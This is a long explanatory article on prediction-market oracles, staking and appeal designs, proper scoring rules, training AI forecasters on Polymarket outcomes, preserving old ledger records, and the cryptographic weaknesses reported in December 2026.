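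If users abandon the false version, a voter who expects most others to lie can earn $550 by voting truthfully and raising the alarm, compared with $10 for lying too. One alarm is enough, so a briber would have to pay off everyone who might raise it. Software that cannot judge the facts could follow the version whose token has the higher price. An attacker could push up the price of the false version for a while, but only by outbidding everybody else for tokens that would soon be nearly worthless. Like EigenLayer's forks, this approach works only if users know the truth and care enough to act on it.

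### Confiscating stake after a later review

Liu and colleagues, a team mostly from Yale and Duke, leave it to the trusted reviewers in their appeal system to identify liars. The required stake comes in before the vote, once somebody has challenged a report:

1. The protocol estimates π from the market's open interest, calculates r and announces a reward for voters.
2. Token holders decide how much stake to commit to that market. The vote goes ahead only if the commitments reach r and no voter's stake has to cover more than it can across several markets.
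3. The vote settles the market and traders collect their money at once, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked. The simulation uses a period of 48 hours.
4. During that time, anyone can appeal, and the reviewers can have the stake confiscated.

The review does not reverse the result, so people who held the wrong shares keep their winnings, and the cheated traders depend on the confiscated stake for compensation. That stake is worth at least π at the time of the vote. If the token's price then falls by 40%, a stake of $3.25 million shrinks to $1.95 million, which weakens the deterrent and leaves the traders $1.3 million short.

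Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no group of voters can profit from false outcomes if step 2 is satisfied, even if its members hold bets and coordinate perfectly. If each attacker were charged r/W dollars for every dollar of stake used to support a false answer, the charges would add up to at least αr, because the attackers used at least αW of stake. That amount equals π, the most they could have gained. Because W is at least r, no attacker's charge in a market would exceed the stake they used there, and the limit across markets ensures that nobody's total charge would exceed their whole stake. The group therefore loses at least as much as it gains.

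The proof assumes that somebody appeals every false result, that the reviewers always judge correctly, and that π includes everything the attackers could gain. An estimate of π based on a market's open interest leaves out bets placed elsewhere and profits from betting against the token, so a market could pass the test and still be worth attacking.

The design must also persuade people to vote, so it offers a fixed sum for each market, which voters share in proportion to their stake. Suppose a market needs $10 of stake. One holder has $100 and would spend $0.90 worth of time checking the facts, while another has $1,000 and would spend $5 worth. If the protocol paid a rate per dollar of stake, the lowest rate to attract anyone would be half a cent, which would bring in the larger holder for $5. A fixed reward of $1 would attract only the smaller holder, who would receive the full dollar.

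To see how large the rewards would need to be, Liu and colleagues took 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026. For each market, they used the open interest and the value of UMA voters' stakes at the time of the challenge. Nobody has recorded what it costs voters to check an outcome, so they simulated that cost 1,000 times for each market under three assumptions. In a further test, they grouped markets that UMA's voters had decided together into 401 batches and used a more cautious method to set the rewards.

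| Average cost of checking, per voter | What the cost represents | Reward sufficient for 99% of single markets | Reward sufficient for 99% of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | A web search by an AI model | About $20 | About $200 |
| $1 | Five minutes of a person's time | About $120 | About $1,002 |
| $4 | Twenty minutes of a person's time | About $480 | About $4,009 |

The single-market figures exclude the 24 of 3,029 markets with the most money at risk relative to the voters' stake. In these, attackers would have profited even if everything they had staked was confiscated. Liu and colleagues would send such markets straight to the reviewers, so a trusted panel would decide the cases most worth attacking.

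UMA's capacity has also shrunk as the dollar value of its voters' stake has declined. On some past dates, the available stake was worth less than the roughly $7.7 million ($5 million / 0.65) needed to secure a market with $5 million at risk.

The rewards look affordable for the other markets. A single forfeited $750 bond would cover 99% of them under any of the three assumptions. The rewards are low largely because checking a fact takes the same time however many tokens a voter has, so one or a few large holders can often supply all the required stake. But a holder who supplies all of it decides the outcome alone, and only the threat of a review discourages them from lying.

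The assumed costs may also be too low for the disputes that matter most. Twenty minutes is enough to check a football score, but not to decide whether a memorandum with Iran met a page of rules. The model also assumes that everyone who accepts the reward checks the outcome and learns the correct answer, but a real voter could copy the market's odds in ten seconds and collect the same reward.

No amount of stake can secure an ambiguous question, such as whether Zelensky wore a suit, because the reviewers would have no clearly false answer to punish.

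## Paying forecasters from the record

Once the oracle records Hale's defeat, Ruth and Omar's contract sends all $100 to whoever gave that result the higher probability. This rule encourages exaggeration, even if both seal their forecasts. Ruth thinks Hale has a 70% chance. If she reports 70% and Omar has reported 80%, she wins only if Hale loses. If she reports 100%, Omar cannot go higher, so she can't lose the bet if Hale wins. Omar, who thinks Hale will probably lose, should report 0% for the same reason, and the ledger would then hold two forecasts that neither of them believed.

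### Paying by score

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting their real probability. The best-known one uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If p is the reported probability of "Yes", and x is 1 when the recorded outcome is "Yes" and 0 when it is "No", the score is

(p − x)²

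Lower is better. When Hale loses, Ruth's 70% scores 0.49 and Omar's 40% scores 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose Ruth's real probability is q. Her report of p scores (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use this identity in *Foresight Arena* to prove that honest reporting gives the best expected score. The second term doesn't depend on what Ruth reports, and the first is zero only when p equals q. When the real probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she is honest and 0.30 if she says 100%.

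A sponsor with a fixed budget can divide it equally among the forecasters and pay each one their share multiplied by (1 − score). With a budget of $100, Ruth would get $25.50, Omar would get $42, and the sponsor would keep the remaining $32.50. The payments cannot exceed the budget, because no score is below zero.

If the forecasters put up the money themselves, the contract can pay each of them

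stake × (1 + average score of the others − own score)

With stakes of $50, Omar gets 50 × (1 + 0.49 − 0.16) = $66.50 and Ruth gets $33.50. The payments always add up to what the forecasters put in. Ruth's report doesn't affect Omar's score if he can't see it, so she still does best by reporting honestly. A single prize for the best score would encourage exaggeration again, since a forecaster with many rivals needs an extreme report to beat them all.

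*Foresight Arena* is a system of this kind for AI programs, which commit to hidden forecasts on Polymarket questions and later reveal them. A contract on Polygon reads the recorded outcomes and calculates the Brier scores. A program's edge is the Brier score of the market price at the deadline minus its own, so a program that copies that price has an edge of zero. If the price implied 60%, the program forecast 80% and the outcome was "Yes", the program scored 0.04 and the market 0.16, an edge of 0.12.

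Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true average edge of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved forecasts, and an edge of 0.01 requires about four times as many. With one mayoral election every few years, Ruth and Omar will never have enough forecasts to tell which of them is better. Although the paper describes the outcomes as settled "trustlessly", they come from a contract that only stores what Polymarket's oracle sent. A wrong vote by UMA's token holders would therefore produce wrong scores.

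### Paying through shares

A market needs no sponsor, because the losers' money pays the winners. Polymarket's original contracts, which the company began to replace in 2026, let anyone split $1 into one "Yes" share and one "No" share. If Ruth bids $0.60 for "Yes" and Omar bids $0.40 for "No", the exchange splits their combined dollar and gives Ruth the "Yes" share and Omar the "No" share.

Merging is the reverse: anyone who holds one share of each kind can return the pair for $1, which keeps the sum of the two prices close to $1. If "Yes" cost $0.58 and "No" cost $0.39, a trader could buy both for $0.97, merge them and make three cents. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $40 million from mismatched prices on Polymarket in the year to April 2025, including mismatches between related markets.

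Merging can replace the oracle if nobody doubts the result. Rahman and colleagues describe "self-settling" markets in which winners buy the losing shares for almost nothing and merge the pairs. If "Yes" drops to $0.002 after Hale's defeat, Omar can complete his hundred pairs for 20 cents and collect $100. This fails if Hale's supporters still hope for a recount and won't sell.

Otherwise, Omar waits for the oracle's answer. The contract stores it as one number for each kind of share: 1 and 0 for "Yes", 0 and 1 for "No", or two equal numbers if every share pays $0.50. Omar must then hand in his shares to claim his money, and the contract destroys them.

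Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part II*, traced 99,283 Polymarket questions that had a recorded payout by 12 July 2026. About 54% paid "No" and 45% paid "Yes", while 410 paid half to each side. In the median question, the first holder to collect winnings did so within 200 seconds of the payout being recorded. The claims on the ledger don't show how much money other winners have yet to collect.

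A trader who pays $0.60 for a share with a 70% chance of paying $1 makes $0.10 on average, so accuracy earns money here too. But profit also depends on how much the trader bets and when. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six AI models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The gap probably has more to do with trading conditions than with how well the models understood the world.

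The economist Robin Hanson combined the two methods in the market scoring rule. Forecasters take turns changing one public probability, and a sponsor pays each of them for improving on the previous score. Suppose Dana, the sponsor, starts at 50% and pays $400 per point of Brier score. Ruth moves the probability to 70%, and Omar then moves it to 40%. When Hale loses, the scores are 0.25, 0.49 and 0.16. Ruth made the forecast worse by 0.24 and owes $96, while Omar improved it by 0.33 and receives $132. Dana pays the difference of $36. She can lose at most $100, because the best possible final forecast improves on hers by only 0.25. Nobody needs to seal a forecast, but everyone must deposit enough to cover a loss.

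### The best report when the record can be wrong

All of these formulas use the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened. Let q be the probability of the event, a the chance that the oracle records "Yes" if the event doesn't happen, and b the chance that it records "No" if the event does happen. The probability of a recorded "Yes" is

r = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the oracle gives a false "Yes" 5% of the time and a false "No" 2% of the time. Then

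r = 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.143

The proof that honesty is best still works, but with r in place of q. A forecaster who believes the event has a 10% chance can expect to earn the most by reporting 14.3%.

With a scoring rule, forecasters have little incentive to report 14.3% instead of their honest estimate of 10%. Reporting 10% adds (0.143 − 0.10)², or about 0.0018, to the expected score, which costs nine cents on a $50 payment. Acting on the same estimate in a market can cost more. Someone who sells 10,000 "Yes" shares at 12 cents, thinking they are worth 10, loses $230 on average because the shares pay out an average of 14.3 cents.

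The formula can also be written as r = a + (1 − a − b)q, which here is 0.05 + 0.93q. Reports therefore range from 5% for an impossible event to 98% for a certain one. The distortion matters most for rare events. For example, an event with a 1% chance gets a report of 5.9%, most of which comes from the oracle's mistakes.

Anyone who knew the two error rates could work backwards from 14.3% to 10%. But nobody publishes the rates for individual questions, and they must be far lower for a question about a football score than for one about whether Zelensky wore a suit. A reader who assumed a false "Yes" rate of 2% instead of 5% would get 12.8%.

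Traders who say they are betting on the vote rather than the event are therefore doing what the contract rewards. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* describes a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025. Late buyers paid 99 to 99.9 cents for "Yes", and the market settled as "Yes" after several disputes, although the administration had released no documents. The 99% price was right as a forecast of the recorded outcome, even though it looks absurd as a forecast about the files.

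Sometimes traders also have to predict what Polymarket will tell the voters. Reticulating's *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World* describes a market on whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would be released by 8 May 2026. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No" after Polymarket issued a clarification, although the evidence was the same. Several voters gave the clarification as their reason.

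Some people who see a price in the news may act on it without knowing that it includes a forecast of the ruling. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that a public price can become a reference point for donors, journalists and political insiders even when it is a poor guide to the real probability.

Journalists do quote such numbers. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, searched 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned prediction markets and found 1,582 sentences quoting odds. Journalists quoted a market about 33% more often in the days after one-sided trading moved its price sharply, though the same news could have caused both the price move and the extra quotes. The researchers estimated that it would take roughly $0.7 million to $1 million of trading to move a price by five points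 and have the move quoted. A manipulator might lose much less than that, since the shares bought would still have some value.

The complaint is strongest for rare events and questions with disputed wording. In a national election with a certified winner, the oracle's error rate is probably too low to matter to readers. For other questions, a newspaper could report "a 14% chance that Polymarket will record a Yes" and link to the rules.

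### Void and half-paid questions

A question may also end without an answer. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that the oracle will record "Yes", a 50% chance that it will record "No" and a 20% chance that nobody will be able to tell. Her best report depends on how the contract treats the last case:

- If it cancels the question and returns the stakes, only the answered cases matter, so she should report 30/(30 + 50) = 37.5%.
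- If it counts the outcome as one half, she should report 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 40%. In a market that pays $0.50 on every share, "Yes" is likewise worth 40 cents.
- If "cannot be determined" is a separate answer with its own share, "Yes" is worth 30 cents.

Only the separate answer gives readers the actual probability of a "Yes". It also removes the windfall from half payment but requires a market with three kinds of share.

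Half payment distorts the price of unlikely events most. Suppose there is a 10% chance of half payment and a 2% chance of "Yes" if the question gets an answer. A "Yes" share is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 cents, of which 5 come from the possible half payment. The half-paid questions Nechepurenko counted are only 0.4% of the total, which would add about 0.2 cents to an unlikely share in an average market. The chance of half payment was clearly much higher for a question such as whether an American strike had destroyed Fordow.

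Cancellation lets forecasters who expect a bad score get their stakes back by persuading the judges that the question was unclear. They have less reason to try if the rules define in advance exactly when a question becomes void.

### Waiting for the money

Even a perfect record may pay too late to reward a good forecast. Suppose a savings account pays 5% a year. A share that is certain to pay $1 in two years is worth

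1/1.05² = $0.907

because that sum would grow to $1 in the account. Anyone who pays $0.95 for the share earns only about 2.6% a year. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, accordingly equates price with probability only for traders who are neutral towards risk and only when ignoring the time value of money.

Delayed payment lowers the value of both answers by 9%, and it can also discourage experts from correcting a wrong price. If everyone agrees that an event has a 3% chance of happening within two years, and both answers pay at the end, "Yes" is worth 2.7 cents today and "No" is worth 88 cents. Together they are worth 91 cents but cost $1 to create. Suppose "Yes" trades at 10 cents. To correct the price, an expert can buy "No" at 90 cents and expect 97 cents in two years, a return of 3.8% a year. The savings account pays more, so the expert leaves the price alone,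 and readers see a 10% chance for an event that every expert puts at 3%.

Interest on the collateral solves this. If the dollar behind each pair of shares earns 5% a year, it grows to $1.1025 in two years, and a share that is certain to win is worth a full dollar today. Ordinary dollar tokens don't pay interest to their holders. Circle, for example, earns the interest on the reserves behind USDC. A contract could hold tokens that do pay interest, but traders would then also depend on whoever invests the money. The interest may justify that risk for a bet on the 2028 election, but not for one that ends next week.

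With a scoring rule, delaying payment makes the reward worth less without changing the best report, as long as every outcome pays on the same date. But many questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline, so a "Yes" can pay early while a "No" can't pay until then. If "Yes" would pay almost at once and "No" in two years, a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% does best to report 52.4%, because money paid sooner is worth more. Holding all payments until the deadline removes this bias, but it makes the winners wait.

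Disputes are too short for interest to matter much. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) notes that an answer of "too early" restarts the process instead of paying anyone, which can add days. But six days' interest at 5% a year is less than a tenth of a cent per share. If a share on the side that clearly won trades at 95 cents during a vote, the five-cent discount mostly reflects traders' fear of a wrong ruling.

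### Paying when nobody can check the outcome

Some questions will never have an outcome for an oracle to report. Nobody can observe how many burglaries Brookfield would have had without its new street lights. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose comparing each forecaster with a later one who has more information. (This is Siddarth Srinivasan, not the investor Balaji.)

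Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and publish their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome in a version of Hanson's rule. If a forecaster moved the probability from p₀ to p₁ and the final forecast is f, the payment is a fixed sum multiplied by

f × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

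Suppose the fixed sum is $100 and Ruth moves the probability from 50% to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, she earns $16.70. If it is 40%, she pays $17.19.

Ruth might exaggerate, because her report influences later forecasters and agreement with the final forecast pays more when both forecasts are confident. But each later forecaster adds information of their own, so her influence fades. Once enough people, say k, have forecast after her, she can no longer gain by misleading the last one, and her best guess at the final forecast is her own honest probability. The last k people have too few successors for this to work, so they get a flat fee.

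The random ending matters because the last forecaster decides what almost everyone else earns. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains, nobody knows they are last until it is too late to exploit the position. If k is 10 and the organiser wants to score 40 people on average, the market should end with probability 1/50 after each forecast. Each forecaster then has an 82% chance of being scored and an 18% chance of receiving the flat fee.

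Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and take part only once. It also assumes that each has at least a little information that, given the truth, is independent of what the others have. This condition would fail if they had all read the same mistaken newspaper article. They could then agree on a false answer and be paid for it, as voters in a token vote can.

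There are other equilibria, such as everyone repeating the previous forecast. No forecast then improves on the one before it, so all the scores are zero. This makes copying less attractive than honesty but doesn't rule it out.

Bayesian Investor's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) points out that if M of the N traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the final forecast is M/N. Five dishonest traders out of fifty would have a 10% chance of setting everyone's pay. That is better than settling on the market price at a known time, which a single rich trader could move. But on a public blockchain one person can trade under many keys, so both the M/N figure and the limit of one forecast per trader would depend on identity checks.

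The post also questions why traders would be honest if they know the truth will never come out. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a "fundamental value". It describes a market on whether psychology experiments would replicate, in which the organisers paid out on the final prices because the replications took so long. None of the participants objected, but they had believed they were forecasting real results, so the case doesn't show that people would forecast well without that belief.

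Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the method with real people. Rahman and colleagues found no working prediction market that uses schemes of this kind, which they attribute to fake identities, shared sources of information and the schemes' complexity. *Evidence Markets* (2026) instead proposes letting traders submit evidence as well as forecasts and settling the market based on that evidence, which somebody has to judge.

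A more cautious design would give each question some chance of a real answer. An organiser with 100 hard questions could wait until all the forecasts were in, pay for a thorough investigation of five questions chosen at random, and pay forecasters only for those five, at twenty times the usual rate. Forecasters would then have a reason to be honest on all 100. This works for questions that are expensive to answer, but not for those that nobody can answer.

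### Training AI forecasters on recorded outcomes

A formula for paying forecasters can also provide the reward for training a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many questions, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative of the Brier score as the reward, so overstating confidence would not raise the model's average reward. Polymarket is a convenient source of questions because each has written rules, a dated outcome and a market price to compare with the forecast.

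Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions. For each question, the model could search the web and read pages from before a cut-off date, but it could not see the market price. On 265 later questions, its average Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, but that lead is far too small to establish with so few questions. Both models did slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any whose market price implied a nearly certain outcome, but the market prices still scored 0.189. Training did improve calibration, as the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

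One of their published examples shows how scoring forecasts against recorded outcomes can reward poor research. The model was asked whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. It found an article from August 2024 and some older history, and its reasoning discussed what Trump might do "if elected 2024". It gave a 20% chance, the recorded outcome was "No", and it received an excellent score of 0.04.

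In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they checked 150 attempts at 30 Polymarket questions by hand. Attempts with reasoning errors were right about the outcome about as often as those without. The researchers therefore ignored outcomes during this stage of training and had a second model grade each stretch of research on criteria such as whether new evidence justified a change in probability.

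Their best model scored 0.147 (lower is better) on 126 Polymarket questions that settled between 31 August and 5 September 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.205, and the human reference, apparently the market price, scored 0.134. Most of the model's improvement came before training on the graded rewards began. Better note-keeping lowered the untrained model's score from 0.221 to 0.193, and training on examples lowered it to 0.162. A second version, trained on the same rewards with a different algorithm, reached only 0.160.

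Old questions also carry a risk of leaks, because the answer may be in the model's original training data or in a web page updated later. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reduced this risk by training on Polymarket questions that settled before mid-December 2024 and testing on ones that settled afterwards. Afifi and colleagues used only questions that settled after their base model's release, blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages with late dates and had another model check the remaining pages. In the Iran example, these filters rejected both pages that the model tried to open, which helps explain why its evidence was outdated.

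Strict cut-off dates leave fewer questions to train on, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the accurate forecast of 10% gets 0.81, where lower is better. Only many similar events can correct this error, and Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that important events often have few close precedents. They suggest using market prices as training targets in some cases, and adding questions from public statistics and news. A price is less noisy than a single outcome, but a model trained on prices also learns the market's mistakes, including wrong guesses about what the oracle will report.

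Wrong labels are harder to notice. A model that learned perfectly from the oracle in the earlier example would predict 14.3% for events with a 10% chance. Polymarket's record still lists Ukraine as having agreed to a minerals deal before April 2025, so a program that copies outcomes from the blockchain would penalise a model for correctly giving that event a low probability. Researchers can drop disputed questions, as *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* did with ambiguous ones. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded a Kalshi market on AI models because the answer depended on which ranking the operator chose. Dropping such questions makes the labels more reliable, but it doesn't remove false outcomes that nobody disputed.

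## Checking and preserving old records

A historian in 2036 who wants to know whether Polymarket's outcomes can be trusted might start with a hard case, the question of whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The recorded outcome is "No", although Strategy sold 32 bitcoins before the deadline.

### Auditing the Strategy question

1. Find the question on the ledger. Polymarket's contracts on Polygon identify each question by a code, which is a hash of the oracle's address, the number of possible answers and a hash of the question's text. The historian can take the code from an old web page and recompute it from the text. The ledger guarantees that the code and text belong together. It doesn't guarantee that the web page linked to the right question, so the historian should also check that people traded shares with that code in the expected amounts.
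2. Confirm the rules. The transaction that opened the question contains them, and its block shows the date. Polymarket's bulletin about late confirmation is a separate entry in a later block. By comparing block numbers, the historian can see which traders bought before the bulletin appeared. The ledger fixes both texts and their order, but not what traders saw on the website.
3. Read the reports, challenges and votes. The entries show which address reported each answer, which address challenged it, and when. UMA's token holders vote on Ethereum, so the historian needs the records of two blockchains. Both guarantee which keys signed, but not which people held them.
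4. Retrieve the evidence. Strategy's filing is on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. Much of the voters' discussion took place on Discord, a chat service where people can delete messages. This step depends entirely on ordinary websites.
5. Compare independent sources. News reports from 1 June mostly repeat the filing, so they are good evidence of when Strategy disclosed the sale but add little about the sale itself. The company's audited accounts for 2026 would be a better check. These are also on ordinary websites.
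6. Check who could have changed the contracts. The ledger shows which addresses had special powers, and whether anyone used them to replace code, pause the question or enter a result by hand. It doesn't show who controlled those addresses.

The historian would find that the vote agreed with the bulletin, which explains the "No". But no entry on either blockchain can show whether Polymarket had the right to require confirmation by the deadline.

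Even to check the steps that the ledger guarantees, most people use an explorer, a website that displays the blockchain's entries in readable form. The explorer's operator could make a mistake or shut down the site. A careful historian would run a copy of the blockchain, or at least compare the same block's hash on several explorers.

### Evidence that disappears

Links are often the first part of an old record to fail. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer available a decade later. Many resolution sources also show only the current state of affairs. The government web page that decided the shutdown market was useful evidence on 13 November 2025, but its owner has had no reason to keep displaying that day's version.

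Storing long documents on a blockchain is expensive, so a contract may hold only a hash of the evidence. A historian can use the hash to check that a copy is genuine, but not to recreate a lost document. IPFS, a network that finds files by their hashes, does not guarantee preservation either, because a file remains available only while somebody stores it.

A front end, the website through which people use a contract, can also go offline while the contract keeps working. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ether came from, lost its website after the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, but its contracts continued to run. If Polymarket's site closed, people with the right software could still collect their winnings. Historians would lose the comments and all unaccepted offers, because Polymarket matches offers on its own servers and records only completed trades on Polygon.

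Someone also has to save the contents of old blocks. Since July 2025, Ethereum's main programs have let operators delete the contents of blocks from before September 2022, which frees 300 to 500 gigabytes. Those blocks include Augur's first markets, from 2018. The programs keep the block summaries, which anyone with a saved copy of the contents can use to prove that it is genuine.

An abandoned blockchain is in more danger. If it uses proof of work, too few miners remain to make rewriting it expensive. A proof-of-stake chain may survive only in private copies once the last validators shut down. Before either happens, someone can hash the whole chain and record the hash in Bitcoin, so that later readers can check that a copy is complete and unaltered.

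### Correcting a false outcome

A blockchain preserves false outcomes just as it preserves true ones. The contract for the Ukraine minerals market still has the false outcome "Yes". Not even the oracle could replace it, because Polymarket's contracts accept a result for each question only once.

The false entry also shows where the money went, which is a good reason to leave it unchanged. A correction should be a new entry, signed by whoever made it, that identifies the old one, gives the right answer and the reason, and includes a hash of the evidence. For the minerals market, it might state that the answer should have been "No" because the two countries did not sign until 30 April.

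Readers have to know that a correction exists and decide whether to believe it. A disappointed trader could publish a false correction to a true outcome, so corrections need a trusted reporter as much as the original entries did. Someone assembling outcomes to train a model could name in advance the archives or reviewers whose corrections will count.

Some entries were correct when they were recorded but are now out of date. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France every year from 1999 to 2005, but was stripped of all seven titles in 2012 for doping. Under most rules, a contract would have been correct to pay his backers after the 2004 race. A later entry should record the lost title without marking the first entry as an error.

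A wrong payment is harder to correct than a wrong record. Nechepurenko's figures show that the first winners usually collect within minutes, and the money may have passed through many wallets by the time anybody proves a mistake. A contract could hold every payment for a month in case of errors, but then all the honest winners would have to wait because of a few wrong outcomes. Without such a hold, the losers need a company to pay them from its own funds, as the plaintiffs in the Strategy case are demanding.

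### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

All of this assumes that signatures and hashes still work in 2036. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Cryptographers designed post-quantum methods to resist quantum computers, which could solve some of the mathematical problems behind today's signatures far faster than ordinary computers.

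The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

Three days earlier, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and two federal security agencies, the NSA and CISA, had announced that discoveries by AI companies affected "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their upgrades immediately. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance lists methods to remove, including some that cryptocurrencies use, but does not say that anyone has broken them. A June executive order had already required federal agencies to replace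 the digital signatures on their most important systems by 2031 and to finish the entire upgrade by 2035.

Any more specific claims are inference or hearsay, and Soghoian (2026) collects the main examples in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list that ordinary computers may be able to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, the kind of mathematics most blockchain signatures rely on. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that somebody had broken one such curve, P-256, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people. Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts use a different curve of the same size, so an attack on P-256 might or might not work on them.

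Soghoian also distinguishes these findings from the lattice papers Anthropic published on 30 November. Most of the new post-quantum standards are based on the mathematics of lattices. Outside cryptographers found the papers interesting but no threat to anything in use, and the two companies say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated.

On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, issued a more concrete warning that today's computers could attack a system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash. It said that the blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The same day, Vitalik Buterin was less confident about the curve that Ethereum's validators use to sign. On the basis of unverified rumours, he called it "maybe within nation-state reach" and "no longer comfortably safe"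 (Halvorsen, 2026, *Buterin*). Nine Bitcoin developers had said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack.

### What a broken signature or hash would allow

A signature shows who wrote an entry, while a hash fixes the entry's content and, once the hash is in a block, its date. Either can fail without the other, and the effect on an old record depends on which one fails.

| What fails | What a forger could do | What would still be good evidence |
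|---|---|---|
| The signatures of ordinary accounts | Sign new forecasts and payments in other people's names, or use an owner's key to change a contract | Entries already in blocks, with their dates |
| The signatures of validators | Forge votes for blocks | Blocks that people had already saved |
| A hash function, because someone can construct two texts with the same hash | Commit to two forecasts at once and reveal the better one | Commitments from before anyone could do this |
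| A hash function, because someone can find a new text to fit an existing hash | Replace the text behind an old time-stamp | Records that somebody had renewed in time |

The disclosed findings have raised concern mainly about signatures. The Ethereum Foundation's *Post-Quantum Ethereum* says the expected result of quantum computers breaking them is theft and impersonation, "not rewriting finalized history". It ranks the keys that control contracts third among the things at risk, after ordinary accounts and the keys of exchanges and similar services. An attacker with such a key could change the rules of an open market or take uncollected winnings, but could not change the recorded outcome of a settled market.

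This is true for people who already have a copy of the blockchain. A newcomer has less protection, because an attacker who could forge old validators' votes could present a false history that appeared to be final. The penalty for cheating would also fail, since contradictory votes would not prove that a validator had cheated if anyone could have signed them.

Suppose Ruth's signed forecast of 70% went into a block in 2027, and someone works out her private key in 2035. The thief can sign a forecast of 30% in her name but cannot get it into a block from 2027. The original remains good evidence that Ruth wrote "70%", as long as nobody could have forged her signature in 2027. That is now harder to check, because someone may be able to exploit a weakness years before the public hears of it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not published when they made their discoveries. Soghoian also raises the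 possibility that the NSA already knew.

*Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* explains that quantum computers weaken hash functions but do not break them. The best known general quantum search method takes about the square root of the usual number of steps. Finding a different text that matches a given SHA-256 hash takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries on an ordinary computer and would take about 2¹²⁸ steps on a quantum computer, which is still far out of reach.

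A mathematical discovery could do more damage, as it did to MD5. But the cryptographers who gave twelve different predictions of the 2008 election the same MD5 hash had to prepare all twelve files together. Nobody has published a practical way to make a new text match an existing MD5 hash, so an honest document time-stamped with MD5 in 1995 is still reasonably good evidence.

### Renewing a time-stamp

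Owners of old records can replace a weakening hash function if they act before it fails. Bayer and colleagues described the method in 1992. Suppose cryptographers begin to doubt SHA-256 in 2034:

1. Ruth combines her original file with its old time-stamp proof.
2. She hashes the combination with a newer function.
3. She time-stamps the new hash on a ledger that also uses a newer function.

If somebody breaks SHA-256 in 2040, Omar can first check the new time-stamp, which shows that the file and the old proof both existed in 2034. Nobody could forge a text to match a SHA-256 hash then, so the old proof must belong to the file, and it dates the forecast to 2027.

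When Ruth renews the timestamp, she has to include the file itself. If she renewed only the old hash, a forger in 2040 could find another text that matches it. The ledger matters too, because OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin's blocks both depend on SHA-256. Even if she hashed her file with a newer function, anchoring the result in Bitcoin in the usual way would still rely on SHA-256, the weak function, to link it to the block. Printing the new hash in a newspaper would avoid this.

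The same procedure protects a signature. If Ruth time-stamps her signed forecast while nobody can forge her signature, it remains useful after somebody can.

### Ethereum's December 2029 target

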